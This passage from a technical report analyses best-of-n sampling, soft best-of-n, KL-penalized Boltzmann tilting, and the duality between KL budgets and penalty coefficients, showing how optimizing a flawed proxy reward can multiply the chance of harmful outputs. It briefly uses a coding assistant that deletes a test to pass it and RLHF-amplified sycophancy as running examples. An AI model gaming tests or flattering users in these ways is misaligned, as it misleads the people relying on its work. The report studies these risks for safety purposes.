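The sum is the probability that two independent draws match, so the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs among the n draws. If no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. The formula is therefore nearly exact when n²δ is much smaller than 1. For best-of-100, the error is at most 0.01 nats if no reply has a base probability above about one in two million. Long replies usually meet this condition easily.

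The condition is conservative. With 10,000 equally likely outputs and n = 100, it allows an error of almost 2 nats, but the actual error is about four millionths of a nat. In the paper's numerical examples with equally likely outputs, the true divergence levels off only when n is roughly as large as the number of outputs.

Let ε be the base model's probability of producing the highest-scoring output. The true divergence is at most ln(1/ε), so once nε is much larger than 1, the formula overestimates it by an amount that grows like ln(nε). Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at n = 20 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", where a few replies take up most of the probability.

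The divergence can also grow in steps. In one of the paper's examples there are five outputs, of which the best has a base probability of one in ten thousand and the others are equally likely. At n = 100, the samples include the best of the four common outputs but probably not the rare one, and the divergence is 1.41 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.62. The divergence stays near 1.41 nats until n is much larger, then climbs towards 9.2 nats as n passes ten thousand. A designer who extrapolated from the divergence at n = 100 would badly underestimate the eventual divergence.

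Plots of reward against KL that used the formula therefore make best-of-n look slightly worse than it is. This can't explain why Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, because correcting the best-of-n figures would widen the difference.

### An estimator for the true divergence

Summing over every possible reply to get the exact divergence is impossible for a language model. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that needs only n and the base probability ε of the reply that best-of-n returned, which the model can compute. Write m = (1−ε)^n for the probability that n fresh draws would all miss that reply. The estimate is

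m · [ln n + (n−1) · ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + (1−m) · ln((1−m)/ε).

When nε is tiny, m is close to 1 and the estimate approaches the usual formula. When nε is large, m is close to 0 and the estimate approaches ln(1/ε), the divergence of a policy that always returns this reply. The estimate always lies between zero and the usual formula. In the two-output table, the estimate is too high by 0.05 nats at n = 2 and nearly exact from n = 10 on.

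If ε is the base probability of the highest-scoring output, the expression is a proven upper bound on the true divergence. Nobody knows which output that is, so the practical version uses the base probability of the returned output and averages over repeated runs. This average is conjectured to be an upper bound too. Tens of thousands of randomly generated tests support the conjecture, but the plain formula is safer for a designer who needs a guarantee. The estimate also varies a lot between runs when a rare, high-scoring output appears in only some of them.

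The paper assumes that all rewards differ, so ties need separate treatment. In the earlier example of a test that 30% of outputs pass, best-of-100 has a divergence of 1.20 nats if it breaks ties at random and close to 3.62 nats if it ranks the passing texts in a fixed order. If each individual text is rare, the estimator gives about 3.62 nats in both cases, which is too high for random tie-breaking. Using the base probability of the reward value, here 0.3, as ε corrects this.

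### Win rate

The win rate is the chance that a reply from the new policy scores higher than a single draw from D, counting a tie as half a win. Comparing best-of-n with a single draw from D involves n + 1 independent draws, and best-of-n gets n of them. Each draw is equally likely to score highest, so without ties the win rate is n/(n+1). That is 67% for n = 2, 91% for n = 10 and 99% for n = 100.

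Beirami and colleagues show that the win rate n/(n+1) is also only an upper bound for discrete outputs. The shortfall is at most (n−1)δ/2, so n/(n+1) is accurate when nδ is small, a weaker condition than n²δ being small. In the two-output model, the win rate can't rise above 75%, because half the time D also produces the better output and the two tie.

Combining the formulas for win rate w and KL removes n:

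KL = ln(w/(1−w)) + 1/w − 2.

Beirami and colleagues conjecture that best-of-n never has a higher win rate for a given KL divergence than this curve allows. The win rate is measured with the same reward used to select the sample, so it will be 99% at n = 100 even if that reward is a poor proxy for quality. It measures how strongly best-of-n has optimized the reward and is no evidence that people would prefer the result.

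### Best-of-n as tilting by the logarithm of the rank

The density ratio of best-of-n can be rewritten as an exponential:

n · u^(n−1) = n · exp((n−1) · ln u) = n · exp(ln u / β), with β = 1/(n−1).

This is exactly Boltzmann tilting, the form that solves the KL-penalized problem, with ln u in place of the reward. The leading n only normalizes the distribution. So best-of-n has a KL coefficient, which is 1/99 for best-of-100. But that coefficient is in units of log-rank per nat, so it doesn't carry over to a penalty on the original reward, where 1/99 might be a very weak limit or a very strong one.

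Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, state the identity for discrete outputs, where it needs an extra term. Keep F and G as the base probabilities of scoring at most as high and strictly lower. The reward that makes best-of-n an exact Boltzmann tilt, again with β = 1/(n−1), is

ln F + (1/(n−1)) · ln(1 + G/F + (G/F)² + … + (G/F)^(n−1)).

For continuous rewards, F and G are equal, so the sum is n for every action and the second term is a constant with no effect. Sessa and colleagues leave the term out in training because it made little difference in their experiments. But it does matter when there are few possible outputs. In the two-output model with n = 10, dropping it raises the chance of the worse output from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 513.

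The logarithm makes best-of-n more sensitive to differences among low-ranked outputs than among high-ranked ones. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 99th raises the log-rank by 0.68, and moving from the 99th to the 99.9th raises it by only 0.009, while falling from the 1st percentile to the 0.1th lowers it by 2.3. The log-rank also stays the same under any increasing transformation of the reward. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that these two properties make the log-rank harder to exploit than the usual reward. They may help when a proxy ranks outputs correctly but scores a few of them far too high. They don't help when the proxy ranks a harmful output highest, because that output's density ratio is n whatever its margin over the others.

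BOND trains a model to imitate the best-of-n distribution, so that one draw from the model replaces choosing the best of n. In the main version, the model repeatedly imitates the best-of-2 distribution of a slowly updated copy of itself. This uses the fact that applying best-of-n M times in a row, starting from D, is equivalent to applying best-of-n^M to D once. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to best-of-1,024.

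Ten successive rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024. Each round is 0.19 nats from the previous one, and these ten steps sum to 1.9 nats, but best-of-1,024 is 5.9 nats from D. Density ratios multiply, so the cap on the ratio to D rises from 2 after one round to 1,024 after ten. Limiting the KL divergence of each round therefore does not replace a limit on the total divergence from D.

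Sessa and colleagues report that, on a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, their method earned more reward for a given KL than ordinary reinforcement learning did with four KL coefficients from 0.001 to 1. Reward and KL both keep rising during training, so nobody has to choose a regularization strength beforehand, which they consider an advantage. For limited optimization it is a drawback, because the limit depends on when someone stops the run. Imitation also gives up the guaranteed cap on density ratios, as Carey's trained quantilizers do.

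### Adding a temperature

Best-of-n gives only coarse control, because n must be a whole number and going from n = 1 to n = 2 already doubles the largest density ratio. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version with finer control. It draws n candidates, then picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/T), where r is the candidate's reward and T is a temperature. As T falls to zero, this becomes best-of-n, and as T grows, it becomes a plain draw from D. If n grows while T stays fixed, it approaches Boltzmann tilting with KL coefficient T.

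*Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* analyses this method for rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and writes β for 1/T. It proves that

KL(π ‖ D) ≤ ln( n / (1 + (n−1) · e^(−1/T)) ).

The proof also shows that the quantity inside the logarithm caps the density ratio, which is more useful for safety. With n = 100 and T = 1, the cap is 2.7. The probability of harm in the running example is therefore at most 2.7 in a million, compared with 100 in a million for ordinary best-of-100, but there is also very little optimization.

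The bound is a poor estimate of KL. At n = 100 and T = 1 it gives 0.98 nats, but the true value with continuous rewards is about 0.04. As T falls to zero, the bound approaches ln n, which is almost one nat above the ordinary best-of-n formula. The paper acknowledges this looseness in its main text, but an appendix says the gap vanishes in the same limit. The best-of-n upper bound rules out the appendix's claim.

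The paper's second result concerns a flawed proxy. Regret is how far the expected true reward falls short of the best achievable. Let C be one divided by the base probability of the top-scoring outputs, calculated once for the proxy and once for the true reward. The regret is at most

√e · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + √(2 ln(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + T · ln C_true.

The error term e depends on the temperature T. At high temperatures it is close to the proxy's mean squared error, and as T falls to zero it rises to the square of the proxy's largest error. Ordinary best-of-n, the T = 0 case, removes the last term of the bound but has the largest e. A positive temperature can make the total smaller when large errors are rare, but with a perfect proxy ordinary best-of-n has the smaller bound.

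This compares upper bounds on regret, and a smaller upper bound does not imply smaller regret. In one of the paper's numerical examples, D produces an optimal output 5% of the time, the proxy mislabels 5% of outputs, and n is 256. The bound is about 9.3 for best-of-n and 5.2 for the soft version at its best temperature. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so regret can't exceed 1 and neither bound rules out any possible regret.

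The experiments are better evidence, though modest. A 1-billion-parameter Olmo model answered prompts from a safety dataset, two reward models of different quality selected from up to 256 replies, and GPT-4o judged how harmless the selected replies were. With the weaker reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and a suitable temperature reduced the decline. But all the scores for that reward model lay between about 0.48 and 0.52 on a normalized scale, so both the decline and the recovery were small. The temperatures came from a grid search, which a designer can repeat only with a trusted measure of the true reward.

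## From KL coefficient to Boltzmann-tilted policy

The policy that maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each action a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(reward/β). This is a Boltzmann tilt by the reward itself, whereas best-of-n is a Boltzmann tilt by the logarithm of the rank. Unlike q or n, β does not determine the KL divergence or the largest density ratio even when rewards are continuous, because both also depend on how rewards are distributed under D. With normally distributed rewards, the density ratio has no upper limit at any β.

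### The policy that maximizes the penalized objective

The objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − β · KL(π ‖ D).

The candidate for the best policy is

π_β(a) = D(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_D[exp(r/β)].

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(a) = β ln(π_β(a)/D(a)) + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward in the objective, the D terms cancel:

J(π) = E_π[ β ln(π_β/D) + β ln Z − β ln(π/D) ] = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π_β).

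The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π_β are the same policy. So π_β is the only maximizer, and the maximum is β ln Z.

*DreOPD* (2026) gives this proof for bounded rewards, which guarantee that Z is finite, though an upper bound is enough. If Z is infinite, as it is for the heavy-tailed rewards in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the objective has no maximum.

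The formula also shows that the objective of any other policy π is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π_β) below the maximum. Suppose two outputs with rewards 0 and 1 are equally likely under D, and β = 1. The best policy picks the better output 73% of the time and has an objective of 0.620. Always picking the better output gives a reward of 1 but a KL penalty of ln 2, so its objective is 0.307. The difference of 0.313 is the KL divergence from "always pick the better output" to the 73% policy. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses the same quantity to measure how much a model loses by training against a flawed judge instead of the true reward.

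Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, obtains the result as a special case of a comparison between two tilts of the same base distribution. For any policy π, and coefficients β₁ and β₂ with normalizing constants Z₁ and Z₂,

KL(π ‖ π_β₂) − KL(π ‖ π_β₁) = ln Z₂ − ln Z₁ + (1/β₁ − 1/β₂) · E_π[r].

The proof uses the fact that the log ratio of two tilts is linear in the reward, so its average under π depends on π only through the expected reward. Taking β₁ → ∞ turns π_β₁ into D and recovers the formula for J.

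The identity has another consequence that matters for conversions. If π has the same expected reward as π_β, then

KL(π ‖ D) = KL(π ‖ π_β) + KL(π_β ‖ D),

so no policy reaches that expected reward with a smaller KL divergence than π_β. The tilt is therefore optimal for KL divergence, as the quantilizer is for the largest density ratio.

The formula long predates its use with language models. Physicists call π_β a Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. Dymetman lists control theory derivations from 2005 and 2007 that language model researchers largely rediscovered.

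### The normalizing constant and the two limits

Rearranging the definition of π_β shows what Z measures. For every action that D can take,

r(a) − β ln(π_β(a)/D(a)) = β ln Z.

The left-hand side is the action's reward minus a penalty of β for each nat by which the policy has raised the action's log-probability. At the optimum, this net reward is the same for every action, because otherwise moving probability towards an action with a higher net reward would improve the objective. In *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use this condition to train a model, adjusting it until the net reward varies as little as possible between replies to the same prompt. The optimal net reward differs between prompts because each prompt has its own base distribution over replies.

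The value β ln Z lies between the average reward under D and the highest reward. As β grows, this value falls towards the average and π_β approaches D.

As β shrinks towards zero, β ln Z rises towards the highest reward. If some action attains that reward, π_β approaches D restricted to the top-scoring actions, which keep their relative frequencies. With no penalty, any split of the probability among those actions would be equally good. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this concentration on a few outputs "distribution collapse". They argue that this is a fault even when the reward is perfect, because a language model should be able to write more than its single best text.

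### The KL divergence at each β

Averaging the logarithm of the density ratio under π_β gives

KL(π_β ‖ D) = E_{π_β}[r]/β − ln Z.

To see how this changes with β, let θ = 1/β and treat ln Z as a function of θ. Its first derivative is the expected reward under π_β, and its second derivative is the variance of the reward under π_β. Differentiating θ · E_{π_β}[r] − ln Z with respect to θ, the two expected-reward terms cancel and leave θ times the variance. Converting back to β,

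d KL / dβ = −Var_{π_β}(r) / β³.

A variance can't be negative, so the KL divergence falls as β rises. It stays constant only if every action with positive probability under D has the same reward. The expected reward falls too, with derivative −Var_{π_β}(r)/β². For large β, the variance is close to its value under D, and the KL divergence is approximately Var_D(r)/(2β²).

The same β can therefore allow very different amounts of movement on different prompts. The model barely moves when a prompt's likely replies all have similar rewards, but moves much further when their rewards vary widely.

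### Two equally likely outcomes

For the two outputs with rewards 0 and 1, the better one has probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−1/β)).

Its density ratio is 2p, and its KL divergence is ln 2 − h(p), where h(p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p.

| β | Chance of the better output | Largest density ratio | KL (nats) | β ln Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 1.05 | 0.001 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.46 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
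| 0.5 | 88.1% | 1.76 | 0.328 | 0.717 |
| 0.2 | 99.3% | 1.99 | 0.653 | 0.863 |
| → 0 | 100% | 2 | 0.693 | 1 |

The KL divergence levels off at ln 2, as it does for best-of-n on the same two outputs. Once β is below 0.2, a measured KL divergence therefore gives very little information about which β produced it.

### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose that rewards under D are normal with mean m and standard deviation σ. Their density is proportional to exp(−(r−m)²/(2σ²)). Multiplying by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another normal density with the same standard deviation, centred on m + σ²/β. The penalty therefore sets how far the whole distribution shifts, and the formulas are simple:

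- expected reward rises by σ²/β;
- ln Z = m/β + σ²/(2β²);
- KL(π_β ‖ D) = σ²/(2β²).

Halving β doubles the gain in reward and quadruples the KL divergence. A designer who knows σ can solve the last formula for β to meet a KL budget.

Mroueh, Dandapanthula and colleagues, and several others use β for the inverse of the coefficient in this report, so their penalty weakens as β grows. With σ = 1, a coefficient of 10 gives a KL divergence of 0.005 nats, but using its inverse, 0.1, by mistake gives 50 nats.

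The density ratio of an action depends on how many standard deviations its reward lies above the mean. Calling that number z,

ρ = exp( zσ/β − σ²/(2β²) ).

This grows without limit as z increases, however large β is. In the worst case for the running example, the harmful actions fill the top millionth of the reward distribution, which starts 4.75σ above the mean.

| β | Gain in expected reward | KL (nats) | Density ratio at 4.75σ | Worst-case chance of harm |
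|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10σ | 0.1σ | 0.005 | 1.6 | 1.6 in a million |
| σ | σ | 0.5 | 70 | 87 in a million |
| σ/2 | 2σ | 2 | 1,800 | 2,950 in a million |

At β = σ the policy's KL divergence from D is only half a nat, yet harm can be 87 times as likely as under D. KL divergence is an average over the policy's choices, and those with a high density ratio are too rare to add much to it.

Harmful actions don't need such extreme scores for the tilt to favour them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that the tilt changes the average of any quantity by its covariance with exp(r/β) under D, divided by Z. The tilt therefore makes harmful actions more likely if the average of exp(r/β) is higher among them than among actions in general. This can happen even when their average *reward* is no higher, so a designer who checked only average rewards would miss it. Suppose the proxy gives harmful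 actions the same average score m as actions in general, but with a standard deviation of 2σ because it judges them less reliably. They then become 4.5 times as likely at β = σ and about 400 times as likely at β = σ/2.

### A cap on the density ratio when rewards are bounded

If all the rewards of actions that D can take lie within a range of width R, the density ratio does have a cap. The numerator of exp(r(a)/β)/Z is at most exp(r_max/β), and Z is at least exp(r_min/β), so

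ρ(a) ≤ exp(R/β).

To keep the ratio at or below a quantilizer's cap of 1/q, it is enough to choose

β ≥ R / ln(1/q).

With R = 10 and q = 0.01, this gives β of at least 10/4.61, or about 2.17. The tilted policy then satisfies the quantilizer's bound on expected cost, because that bound depends only on the cap.

The condition on β is sufficient but often stricter than necessary. For the two equally likely outputs with β = 0.2, the bound allows a density ratio of 148, while the true maximum is 1.99. A designer who knows the average reward under D can use a smaller β. Z is at least exp(average/β) by Jensen's inequality, so the bound depends only on the gap between the average and highest rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 10 with an average of 6, a β of 4/4.61, or 0.87, keeps the density ratio at or below 100.

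A bounded reward also limits the KL divergence. If the reward has range R, its variance is at most R²/4, and integrating the derivative found earlier gives a KL divergence of at most R²/(8β²). For R = 10 and β = 2.17, this limit is 2.65 nats. *PoEM* (2026) derives an expression of the same form for the divergence between policies tilted by two rewards whose difference has a limited range.

The simple cap is almost exact when a rare group of actions gets the top score and all other actions get the bottom score. If the harmful actions in the running example score 10 and all others score 0, the probability of harm at β = 2.17 is one in ten thousand, the same as the quantilizer's worst case. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a one-in-a-million failure is a large risk for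 a model that answers billions of queries. Over a billion queries, this tilt would raise the expected number of failures from 1,000 to 100,000.

Errors in β are also more dangerous than errors in q. Dividing β by 3 cubes the cap, from 100 to a million, which in this example raises the probability of harm from one in ten thousand to one in two. Dividing q by 3 can at most triple that probability. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse essentially this case, a judge that overrates a few rare bad outputs. They note that the judge looks accurate on samples from the base model because those samples almost never include the outputs it gets wrong.

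For the same reason, nobody can determine R from a sample. If a thousand sampled outputs have rewards between 0 and 10 but harmful outputs outside the sample would score 20, then β = 2.17 allows a density ratio of 10,000 and a probability of harm of about 1%. Mroueh adds that most reward models have no built-in limit on the reward, because their last layer can output any number. A designer who wants the guarantee has to impose a range, for example by clipping the scores.

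The cap also applies to a single decision, and the density ratio can grow over a sequence of them. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) considers an agent that repeatedly chooses between two actions with rewards 1 and 0, starting from an even split. Taking the rewarded action N times in a row has a density ratio of (2p)^N, where p is the tilted policy's probability of choosing that action. At β = 1, the ratio is 1.46 after one step and exceeds 100 after thirteen.

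### The tilt as a Bayesian update

Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π_β as Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and π_β is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. Then exp(r/β) is the probability that the text is inoffensive, so π_β is the base model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) keeps β in the proof and applies it to an agent's whole sequence of states.

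On this reading, β sets how much weight the evidence gets. Suppose one text is inoffensive with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.45. At β = 1, the tilt doubles the odds of the first text relative to the second. At β = 1/2, it quadruples them, as if two independent judges had given the same verdict, and at β = 2, it multiplies them by only 1.41. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise describes a strong KL penalty as a modest update. A small β treats a proxy's scores as very reliable evidence, even when the proxy is flawed.

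The derivation by Korbak and colleagues requires rewards that are never positive, because exp(r) has to be a probability. Any reward with an upper limit can be made to meet this condition by subtracting a constant, which leaves π_β unchanged. Normally distributed rewards can't meet it because they have no upper limit, which is also why their density ratio has no cap.

When the highest reward is exactly 0, the Bayesian reading also gives a way to sample from π_β. The sampler draws an action from D, accepts it with probability exp(r/β), and otherwise draws again. On average it accepts a fraction Z of the draws, and the largest density ratio is 1/Z. A quantilizer can sample the same way, but its acceptance probability is 1 for actions that pass its threshold and 0 for the rest, so it accepts a fraction q. Z therefore corresponds to the quantile size here, although calculating Z from β requires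 knowing the distribution of rewards.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. They also say it doesn't yet explain why, in one set of experiments with human feedback, expected reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. Eliminating β from the formulas for normal rewards gives a gain of σ · √(2 · KL), which has the same square-root form. But that formula describes the optimal policies for different values of β, while the experiments followed a model through one training run, so it explains at most part of the pattern.

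## Converting a penalty coefficient into a budget and back

A KL coefficient β and a KL budget Δ limit the same divergence. Unless the rewards are heavy-tailed, every positive budget corresponds to exactly one coefficient, which is zero if the budget is too large to restrict the policy. The conversion comes from Lagrangian duality, which relates constraints to penalties. Duality also covers budgets on expected cost, but the corresponding penalty weight may not produce the intended policy.

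### Constraints, penalties and multipliers

A constrained problem looks for the policy with the highest expected reward f(π) among those whose cost g(π) is at most a budget b. The cost can be any quantity that the designer wants to limit, including KL divergence. The penalized version allows any cost but charges λ for each unit above the budget:

L(π, λ) = f(π) − λ · (g(π) − b), with λ ≥ 0.

L is the Lagrangian and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. The term λb is the same for every policy, so maximizing L over policies amounts to maximizing reward minus λ times cost.

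A designer can always convert a penalty coefficient into a budget by measuring the KL divergence of the policy that maximizes the penalized objective. Suppose that policy has a KL divergence of 3 at some positive coefficient. Any policy with more reward and a KL divergence of 3 or less would score higher on the penalized objective, so no such policy exists. The penalized solution therefore also has the highest reward possible under a budget of 3.

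Going from a budget to a weight takes more work. For each λ, let the dual function d(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. If a policy is within the budget, g(π) − b is zero or less, so the penalty term cannot reduce L below f(π). Therefore d(λ) is an upper bound on the best reward within the budget, and the λ that minimizes d gives the lowest such bound.

The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best reward. If the gap is zero, which is called strong duality, every solution of the constrained problem also maximizes the penalized objective at the λ that gives the lowest bound.

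### The coefficient that matches a KL budget

For a KL budget, the cost is KL(π ‖ D), the budget is Δ and the multiplier is β. The tilted policy π_β maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence, and the maximum is β ln Z. Adding βΔ gives the dual function:

d(β) = βΔ + β · ln E_D[exp(r/β)].

Its derivative is Δ + ln Z − E_{π_β}[r]/β. The last two terms are minus the KL divergence of the tilted policy, so

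d′(β) = Δ − KL(π_β ‖ D).

The KL divergence falls as β rises, so the dual function decreases until the divergence equals the budget Δ and then increases. At this minimum, the dual function equals β · KL + β ln Z, which is the expected reward of the tilted policy π_β. The duality gap is therefore zero, and π_β is the best policy within the budget.

*Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Hu and Hong, 2013) proves this for a planner finding the worst expected loss among all distributions within a KL budget of a best guess. Finding the worst loss is the same maximization as finding the best reward.

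The two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 1 give a quick check. Suppose the budget is 0.328 nats.

| β | βΔ | β ln Z | d(β) | KL of the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.28 | 0.512 | 3.79 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.328 | 0.620 | 0.948 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.164 | 0.717 | 0.881 | 0.328 |
| 0.2 | 0.066 | 0.863 | 0.928 | 0.653 |

The dual function reaches its minimum at β = 0.5, where the tilted policy picks the better output 88.1% of the time. The policy's expected reward is therefore 0.881, which equals the dual function's value at that point.

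### The coefficient as a shadow price

Let V(Δ) be the best expected reward within a budget of Δ. Raising the budget by a small amount δ raises d(β) by βδ at every β. The minimizing β also shifts slightly, but d is flat at its minimum, so the shift has almost no effect on the minimum value. Hence

dV/dΔ = β.

The coefficient β is the extra expected reward that one more nat of budget makes possible. Dymetman starts from a target expected reward μ and finds the smallest KL divergence that achieves it. This divergence is the maximum over θ of θμ − ln Z, with θ = 1/β. Its slope with respect to μ is the maximizing θ, so 1/β is the number of nats that a further unit of reward requires.

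For normally distributed rewards with mean m, the tilted policy has a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²). Setting this equal to Δ gives

β = σ / √(2Δ).

The best reward is then m + σ²/β = m + σ√(2Δ). Its derivative with respect to Δ is σ/√(2Δ), which agrees with the formula for β.

| KL budget (nats) | KL coefficient | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | σ | σ |
| 2 | 0.50σ | 2.00σ |
| 4.61 | 0.33σ | 3.03σ |
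| 10 | 0.22σ | 4.47σ |

At a budget of 4.61 nats, β is 0.33σ per nat, so adding 0.1 nats should raise the best gain by 0.033σ. It does, from 3.035σ to 3.068σ. For larger increases, β overstates the benefit because the gain from each extra nat falls as the budget grows. Adding a whole nat raises the best gain by 0.31σ.

Under D, the probability of a reward at or above V(Δ), the minimum of the dual function, is at most exp(−Δ), which is 1% for a budget of 4.61 nats. Hu and Hong make this connection by showing that a KL-budget constraint coincides with a standard approximation to constraints that must hold with a given probability. The bound is loose for normal rewards. With a 4.61-nat budget, V(Δ) is 3.03σ above their mean, and they reach it only about 0.12% of the time.

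### How far the formula depends on the tails

If the rewards are not normal, knowing σ is not enough to convert a budget. For exponential rewards with the same standard deviation, the coefficient that matches 4.61 nats is 1.15σ, three and a half times the 0.33σ for normal rewards. Using 0.33σ with exponential rewards would leave no optimal policy, because Z is infinite whenever β is σ or less.

With still heavier tails, Z is infinite at every β. Hu and Hong prove that the best expected reward is then infinite for every positive budget. A hard KL limit therefore protects against the heavy-tailed errors in *Catastrophic Goodhart* no better than a penalty does, and no finite coefficient corresponds to the budget.

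More cautious conversions exist for light tails. If all rewards lie within a range of width R, the bound of R²/(8β²) on the KL divergence from the previous section shows that

β = R / √(8Δ)

keeps the policy within the budget. For R = 10 and Δ = 4.61, this coefficient is 1.65. The policy may use much less than the budget, since the bound assumes the widest possible spread of rewards.

Mroueh proves that when the tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy gains more than σ√(2 · KL). The matching coefficient can still exceed its value for that normal distribution, σ/√(2Δ), but by at most a factor of two. This is because V is a concave function of the budget, so its slope at Δ is at most its average slope up to Δ, which is at most 2σ/√(2Δ).

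### When the constraint is slack

A constraint is slack if loosening it further has no effect on the best reward. Its shadow price is then zero. Hu and Hong show that the minimizing β is zero exactly when there is a highest reward, D gives that reward a positive probability κ, and

Δ ≥ ln(1/κ).

The right-hand side is the KL divergence from D of D restricted to the top-scoring actions. A budget above this limit is slack, meaning that it doesn't restrict the policy. The coding assistant deletes the test with base probability 1/16, so its limit is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. If 30% of a model's outputs pass a test, the limit is ln(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. A budget of 4.61 nats is therefore slack for both rewards. Normally distributed rewards have no highest value, so no budget is ever slack for them.

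All slack budgets have a coefficient of zero, so the coefficient doesn't determine the budget. Setting β to exactly zero is also risky, because the policy can then always write the same passing text. If that text has a base probability of one in a billion, the policy's KL divergence is 20.7 nats, far above a budget of 4.61. A tiny positive β avoids this problem.

Only D satisfies a budget of zero, and no finite β returns D unless all rewards are equal. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey of planning under uncertain probabilities, accordingly assumes a positive budget in its general duality theorems for divergence limits.

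### Budgets on expected cost

Agents that act over many steps often have limits on energy, time or side effects, which a later section discusses. The standard model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds one or more costs and limits the expected total of each. Future rewards and costs are usually discounted, so one that is t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, with γ below 1.

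*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a small grid by one of two bridges. The shortest path uses the unsafe bridge, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid that bridge with 99% probability.

The conversion becomes difficult in an even smaller example, where an agent has four policies and the designer subtracts λ times the expected cost from the expected reward.

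| Policy | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 3 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −10 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | −4 | −10 |

C has the highest score when the weight λ is below 2, B when λ is between 2 and 4, and A when λ is above 4. E never has the highest score, because it beats B only if λ is below 1/2 and beats C only if λ is above 5.

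Yet E is the best choice under a budget of 3 if the agent must commit to one of the four policies. The dual function gives an upper bound of 8 for that budget, while E earns 5, so the duality gap is 3. The gap disappears if the agent can randomize. Following B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 2/3 earns 8 at an expected cost of 3, so E is no longer the best choice.

Now suppose the budget is 2. The best policy follows B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, for an expected cost of 2 and a reward of 6. The matching weight is 2, but at that weight B, C and every mixture of the two tie for the best score. The cost jumps from 4 at λ = 1.99 to 1 at λ = 2.01, and no weight reliably gives a cost of 2.

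The conversion is not one-to-one in either direction. Every budget between 1 and 4 corresponds to a weight of 2, and a budget of exactly 1 corresponds to any weight from 2 to 4.

### Strong duality for constrained reinforcement learning

Randomizing closed the gap in the four-policy example, and Paternain and colleagues prove that it does so for constrained Markov decision processes in general. Their theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, optimization over all randomized policies, and at least one policy that strictly satisfies every constraint (Slater's condition).

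The result isn't obvious, because the expected reward in a problem with many steps is not a concave function of the policy. The proof describes each policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Expected reward and cost are linear in this measure, and any mixture of two achievable measures is also the measure of some policy. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the budget, and Slater's condition then implies that the gap is zero.

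*Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) treats the result as standard and also cites a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It considers Slater's condition mild because designers usually know some policy that satisfies the constraint easily. Such a policy also limits how large the matching weight λ can be, because the best reward within the budget is at least the known policy's reward plus λ times its unused budget. With a budget of 2, policy A leaves 2 units unused and earns nothing, so λ is at most 6/2 = 3, while its true value is 2. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) uses a bound of this kind to set the largest multiplier its algorithm allows.

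The requirement to consider every randomized policy is harder to meet, because a neural network with a fixed number of parameters can't represent all of them. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* warns that strong duality generally fails in that case. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss. Suppose the network can match any policy's action probabilities in every state, with absolute differences that sum to at most ε. The minimum of the network's dual function is then below the true best reward by at most

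(B₀ + λB) · ε/(1 − γ),

where B₀ and B are the largest one-step reward and cost, and λ is the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. With B₀ = B = 1, λ = 2, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 3, compared with a largest possible total reward of 100. In the grid experiment the gap grew as the policies became coarser, and with a very coarse one the agent failed to learn the task.

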